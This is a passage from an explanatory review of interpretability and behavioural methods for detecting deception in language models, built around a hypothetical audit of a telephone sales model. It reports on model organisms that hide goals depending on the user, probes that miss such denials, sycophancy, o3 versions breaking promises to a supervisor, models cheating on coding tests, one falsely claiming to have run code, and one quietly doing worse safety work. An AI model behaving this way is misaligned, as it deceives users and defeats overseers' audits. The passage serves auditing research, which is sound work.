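### The same denial under two prompts

Hollinsworth and colleagues suspected that the maths organism didn't take its denials to be false when it made them. When they put a maths question and a deliberately wrong answer before the question about the organism's goals, the axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They conclude that the organism had the relevant belief only once it had an example in its context. In Chalmers's terms, a standing belief had become a judgment.

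A simpler explanation is that when the conversation contains a wrong answer, the denial contradicts visible text, which is the kind of lie the probe learned to detect from its training data. The experiment shows that the probe can detect this denial under favourable conditions, but not that the organism had a hidden belief all along.

The Bird Labs organism is clearer evidence that beliefs can depend on the prompt. It pursues its goal only if one line of the prompt identifies the user as a business customer. It behaves like the original model for users of the free version, and denies having the goal in much the same words. The axial probe flagged only 2% of the denials to free users at a threshold where it caught 94% of the lies told to business customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the organism takes on a different *persona* for each type of user, and that the free-user persona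 "believes" it has no such goal.

If so, the probe was right both times, but an auditor who tested only the free version would have learned nothing about the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to using probes for thorough audits before release. (Researchers have also looked for directions in the activations that correspond to personas themselves.)

### Habit, persona or bad fit

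These experiments suggest three reasons why a probe might miss trained-in deception. The model may have a habit and no relevant belief. It may have a different belief, perhaps only while in a certain persona. Or it may have the belief, but the probe was badly fitted.

Of the possible explanations for a probe's failure, bad fit has the most direct evidence. Von Klinski and colleagues changed only the probe, and it detected falsehoods that most earlier probes had missed. Hollinsworth and colleagues got a similar result for trained-in secrets, although they changed several things at once. When a probe fails, researchers should therefore suspect the probe itself first.

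Changes of persona also cause some failures, as the Bird Labs organism shows, though whether they count as failures depends on what we want to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so a flat-earther character lies about the shape of the Earth even if it is "sincere" in that role. They chose this definition because users are exposed to the same falsehood either way. Hollinsworth and colleagues focus on what the model believes in the conversation where it speaks. Two probes could therefore disagree about the same sentence and both be right, each under a different definition.

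Habit without belief is the hardest of the three to demonstrate, and the results from the best organisms don't show how common it is. Both groups kept only lies where the secret appeared in the organism's written reasoning. Organisms that had only learned to produce a denial would mostly have failed this check, so the results leave them out. The older organisms with passwords are more plausible examples of habits, but nobody has established what they believe.

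The way researchers make model organisms also makes belief more likely than habit. Cooney and colleagues trained theirs on replies generated with a prompt that described the secret, and those replies included reasoning about it. They warn that the resulting models may still resemble instructed ones. The sales model's training rewarded only signatures and never required it to write about the fee. Such training could easily produce a habit rather than a belief, and FAR.AI's success with model organisms doesn't show that a probe would detect a habit. Concealment can also arise without anyone designing it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

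The investigator can still narrow down the explanations for her own failed probe. She could take the copy of the model from before its sales training and instruct it to promise every hesitant customer that they can leave for free, even though the contract has an exit fee. Cooney and colleagues made this comparison with the gender secret. If her probe misses the instructed lies too, the probe is probably at fault. If it catches them but misses the same sentences from the trained model, training has changed something the probe relies on.

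To find out what, she could run a second probe for "this contract has an exit fee" during the trained model's sales chats, and compare its readings on contracts with and without a fee. If the model represents the fee correctly as an ordinary assistant but represents it as absent when selling, its belief has changed with its role. If it represents the fee correctly even while promising a free exit, and the first probe still finds no sign that it takes the promise to be false, a habit becomes the more likely explanation, especially if removing the fee from the contract doesn't change the promise.

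## How could a deceptive skill be found without reading beliefs?

The investigator can show that something in the sales model makes it mislead customers, even if she hasn't established what it believes. She can look for a trait, a mechanism or a change that training made, or she can alter the model's circumstances and watch what it does.

### Traits and personas

In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions in the activations that correspond to character traits. *Persona Matters* (2026) describes how to compute one, here for flattery:

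1. Write five pairs of opposed instructions. One of each pair tells the model to flatter the user and the other tells it to be blunt.
2. Collect the model's replies to the same 20 questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Have another model grade the replies, and keep only coherent ones that clearly show flattery or bluntness.
4. Average the activations over the flattering replies and over the blunt ones, then subtract the second average from the first.

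This is the same subtraction that gives the simplest truth probe, and researchers score new replies with the result in the same way.

None of this requires a proposition that the model takes to be true, but someone has to think of the trait. It also assumes that a model flatters unprompted in much the same way as when told to. The vector may also represent something broader than the trait. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a direction meant to capture sycophancy captured agreement in general. Pushing a model away from that direction also cut its agreement with some correct claims by 30%.

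In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) built a direction for deception from whole characters. They had small Llama models play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, then subtracted the average for the honest roles from the average for the deceptive ones. The resulting direction helped identify deceptive replies in datasets not used to build it.

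In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested this on larger models with Liars' Bench. They added ten roles, including four characters who know an answer but claim not to. On Llama 3.3 70B, the new persona direction had an average AUROC of 0.899 over five kinds of lie. A probe trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive, and read at the same layer, averaged 0.778.

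Al Zami and colleagues then checked what the direction was detecting. In one part of the benchmark, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. A direction built from the ten new roles alone flagged 88% of the false denials there, but also 95% of the honest ones, so it was mostly detecting the words of a denial. The researchers therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all worded "I do not know the answer." Their three main persona directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72, but some random directions reached 0.733 because the lies and honest replies answered different questions.

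The researchers built a *knowledge direction* to separate lies from honest denials with identical wording. They wrote 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, put the same denial after each, and subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. The direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies. It also beat random directions on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where they had only 34 lies to test.

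The knowledge direction comes close to reading a belief, but it detects whether the model has an answer, not whether the model takes its denial to be false. Adding it to the persona direction made little difference overall on Llama (0.906 against 0.899). When Al Zami and colleagues allowed the combined detector to flag 1% of honest answers, it caught 38% of the lies, fewer than the persona direction alone (47%). On Qwen, the persona direction did worse than chance. In an outside competition for lie detectors, the combination would have come 16th out of 30.

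Lies that models had been trained to tell were a harder test for the knowledge direction. On a version of Llama trained to conceal the user's gender, it scored 0.861, while random directions reached 0.824. On a Mistral model trained to conceal the same fact, it scored 0.440.

A persona direction might still flag the sales chats if training has made the model behave like a spin doctor. The investigator should also run it on chats where the contract has no exit fee, so the same promise is true. If the scores are just as high there, the direction is detecting a way of speaking that honest salespeople also use.

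### Switching parts off

A trait direction can accompany a behaviour without producing it, but researchers can test what produces the behaviour by disabling parts of the model. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" and set the output of various components to zero. If the model tended to tell the truth without a component's output, that component had helped to produce the lie.

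Much of the computation that produced the lies happened at a few formatting tokens between the question and the reply. When the researchers converted middle-layer activations at these tokens into words, wrong answers such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" already appeared. Information about the subject of the question reached these tokens around layer 10, and information from the words that asked for a lie reached them around layers 11 and 12. The result then reached the final token around layer 13. Switching off just 12 of the 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to about the model's error rate when it tries to answer such questions correctly, which was under 10%.

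Huan and colleagues also simulated a salesperson who talks to a buyer for three rounds. Here they pushed the model's activations along a direction for honesty instead of switching anything off. This made the salesperson more honest, with a smaller drop in sales than changing its prompt caused.

The method needs lies that the researchers can produce at will and recognise, but it doesn't need a theory of how the model encodes truth. Its weakness here is that the model is instructed to tell those lies. If the 12 heads encode "the user wants a lie", disabling them would stop instructed lies but wouldn't affect the sales model, which isn't told to lie.

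Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied a behaviour that the model hadn't been instructed to produce. They used science questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly by itself but gets wrong when the user writes, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". They ran the model with and without the opinion, then copied activations from the run without it into the run with it, one layer at a time, to see where this restored the right answer. The opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, but the model's answer wasn't fixed until layer 17.

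A small set of early heads carried the user's opinion. Disabling them removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected the model's accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. Mostly the same heads mattered when the questions weren't multiple-choice, but different heads were responsible when the user wrote only "Are you sure?" In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread over more heads.

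A search of this kind can also miss a mechanism because the model has redundant components. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found heads involved in sycophancy that can substitute for one another, so disabling one may change little. The investigator would have to disable groups of heads before concluding that the sales model has no identifiable mechanism for its promises.

### Comparing the model with its earlier self

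The telephone company can shorten the search by using its copy of the model from before sales training. Grafting, described earlier, uses such a copy to look for the changed weights that matter. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes another method, Watch the Weights, which finds the directions that the changed weights write most strongly into the residual stream.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then converted this difference into words and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. With the difference added, a model that had learned false facts about baking began to produce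 recipes in reply to unrelated requests.

An AI agent that saw these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 model organisms. The best agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. But the broad aim is often just a topic, and the agent that saw the results gave a detailed and mostly correct description for only 30% of the organisms.

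The traces seem to come from training on very uniform data. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents did badly in every case. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant also left almost no trace. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) did better on mixed data by comparing the two models' scores for every possible next token. It needs only those scores, so an auditor could use it without seeing inside the models. In another test, it found words related to about a third of the biases that researchers had planted in a model.

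Even these results may not carry over to models that acquired their behaviour differently. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained the same quirks into small models by seven methods and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often. How easily researchers could find a quirk by examining a model's internals still varied greatly. It was often harder to find when its examples were part of the model's ordinary training, and usually much harder when the model learned it from another model's replies.

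The sales model's training was narrow, which should help. But if a comparison produced the words "contract", "upgrade" and "free", the investigator would know only that the model had learned to sell telephone contracts. She would need the phrase about leaving at any time to stand out, and even then she would have to check it against the contract herself.

### Changing what the model believes

She can also find out whether a behaviour depends on a belief without finding the belief. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with early versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. They tested whether the models did what users and developers wanted or what the models thought their *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's work in training, would reward. These usually coincide, so ordinary behaviour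 can't show which one a model is following.

The researchers took two copies of the same model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

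Both copies then promised a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish the job. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader wants the task finished | Believes the grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. The documents had to set two parties against each other because a model can infer what one party wants from what another requires. In a pilot, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain coding style, and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

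A behaviour that stays the same whichever set of documents the model has learned looks like a habit. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult software tests as "skip", which it might do whatever it believes about its grader. By contrast, they tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and its behaviour on a neutral point of coding style differed between sets of documents by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The documents never mentioned the cheating, so this model seems to have learned something more general than a trick.

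Researchers could train one copy of the sales model on documents saying that the company has abolished exit fees, and another on documents saying that every contract has one. If both copies promised a free exit equally often, the promise would not depend on what the model believes about exit fees. That result would be stronger evidence of a habit than getting the same promise after deleting the fee from the contract in the prompt, since the model might never use the contract while selling but still rely on what it learned about fees in training.

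Finding no gap can be misleading, though. The model may not have acquired the new belief, or may not recall it at the right moment. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often state an implanted fact when asked but failed to use it in a task. They needed many attempts to get the documents right, and they warn that a null result on an unfamiliar model would be ambiguous. The investigator should first confirm that the copies act on the new belief in another situation, such as advising customers who want to leave. Even a promise that didn't depend on the fee might depend on some other belief, such as that customers like to hear it.

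### Watching what the model does

Only tests of behaviour can measure how good a model is at a deceptive skill. A simple test for sycophancy, used in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), counts how often a model's answer changes from right to wrong once the user states a mistaken belief. The comparison is needed because, as *THESIS-MoE* (2026) points out, agreeing with a user isn't sycophantic if the model would have given the same answer anyway.

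The results hold only for the situations tested. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, the model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time when the prompt was casual, but 5% of the time when it was neutral and 2% when it was written as if by an expert. An auditor who wrote only neutral prompts would have reported that the model was rarely sycophantic.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found a way to reduce this problem. They trained models to behave badly, for example by being sycophantic, only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. Ten prompting techniques that left out this cue could not distinguish these models from harmless controls. Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned a small, random share of each model's weights on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour. Models that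 already had the behaviour learned it faster than the controls. The share had to be large enough for the models to learn anything, but limited, because both kinds of model learned the behaviour easily when all the weights were trained.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. A Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, though ordinary test prompts didn't reveal this. For this behaviour, training 5% of an adapter's weights produced 64% of the effect of training all of them, but it had no effect for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs. The auditor still has to guess the behaviour and find something to compare it with, and Kane and colleagues haven't tested the method against others in a realistic audit. The method also can't show whether the hidden behaviour involves a belief.

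### A test for flattery

Researchers can combine these methods to investigate one suspected skill. Suppose the telephone company also worries that its model flatters customers into buying unlimited data. A customer who uses very little data writes, "I think I need the unlimited plan." The model, which has access to the customer's usage, tells the customer that they clearly know what they need and sends the form.

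The investigator first tests the model's behaviour. She writes chats in which light and heavy users say either that they need the unlimited plan or that the basic plan will do, and a version of each chat in which the customer gives no opinion. Suppose the model recommends the unlimited plan to 20% of light users who give no opinion and to 85% of those who say they need it. The stated opinion then accounts for the difference of 65 percentage points. If the model also agrees with heavy users who wrongly prefer the basic plan, it is agreeing with customers whichever plan they favour. If it corrects those heavy users and agrees only with customers who want to spend more, it is promoting the more expensive plan.

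She should count praise separately from agreement, since *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that the two behaviours have different causes inside models. She also has to check whether the praise persuades customers to sign. If they sign just as often when she removes it from the replies, the model has a habit of flattering but no skill at persuading people by flattery.

Next, she looks for two propositions. One is "this customer is wrong about what they need". As with Noor's belief about the milk, a linear probe can detect this only if the model has already combined two facts, here the customer's usage and their opinion. The other, which an intellectualist would expect, is "praise is a way to get this customer to sign". She can test for this one by changing it, using documents to teach one copy of the model that praise wins customers over and a second copy that it puts them off.

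Finally, she computes one persona vector for flattery from the copy saved before sales training and another from the current model, and tests both on the chats. One vector may not detect every kind of flattery. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained separate probes for sycophancy about facts and about opinions. In a Gemma model, each probe worked nearly as well on the other kind, but in a Llama model their AUROCs fell by 0.22 and 0.30.

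| Test | Readable belief | Readable trait without a belief | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for "this customer is wrong" | Works in the flattering chats and for new products | Works when the model gives neutral advice, but not when it flatters | Fails when the model flatters |
| Persona vector for flattery | May work too | Separates flattering replies from plain ones on the same subject | Does no better than random directions |
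| Editing the activations | Changing the reading to "this customer is right" changes how the model treats them | Removing the vector reduces flattery and leaves neutral advice alone | No edit reduces flattery alone |
| Teaching copies that praise works or backfires | The copies flatter to different degrees | Both flatter equally | Both flatter equally |

The results in different rows may support different columns. If the probe works but neither editing nor teaching makes any difference, the model registers the customer's mistake but doesn't use it. If the copies differ but no probe succeeds, the flattery depends on a belief that the model encodes in some way she can't read. Only failed tests support the last column, so, as with the exit fee, she should first check that the same tests succeed on a copy trained to flatter customers it knows are wrong.

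Existing work suggests what she might find. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that in every model it tested, the attention heads that matter most for sycophancy also matter most for lying about facts. The paper's title makes the stronger claim that models register the user's error. The shared heads make that claim more plausible but don't establish it, because two behaviours can use the same heads without involving the same belief.

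Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the answer may depend on how the user applies pressure. When the user stated an opinion, the early heads strongly encoded the user's answer but not the correct one, and the later heads retrieved the user's answer. The model may therefore never have represented the user as wrong, although it could have encoded the correct answer somewhere the researchers didn't probe. When the user wrote only "Are you sure?", the model had already given the correct answer, and a different set of heads suppressed it. The investigator should therefore test customers who say what they want separately from customers who only hesitate.
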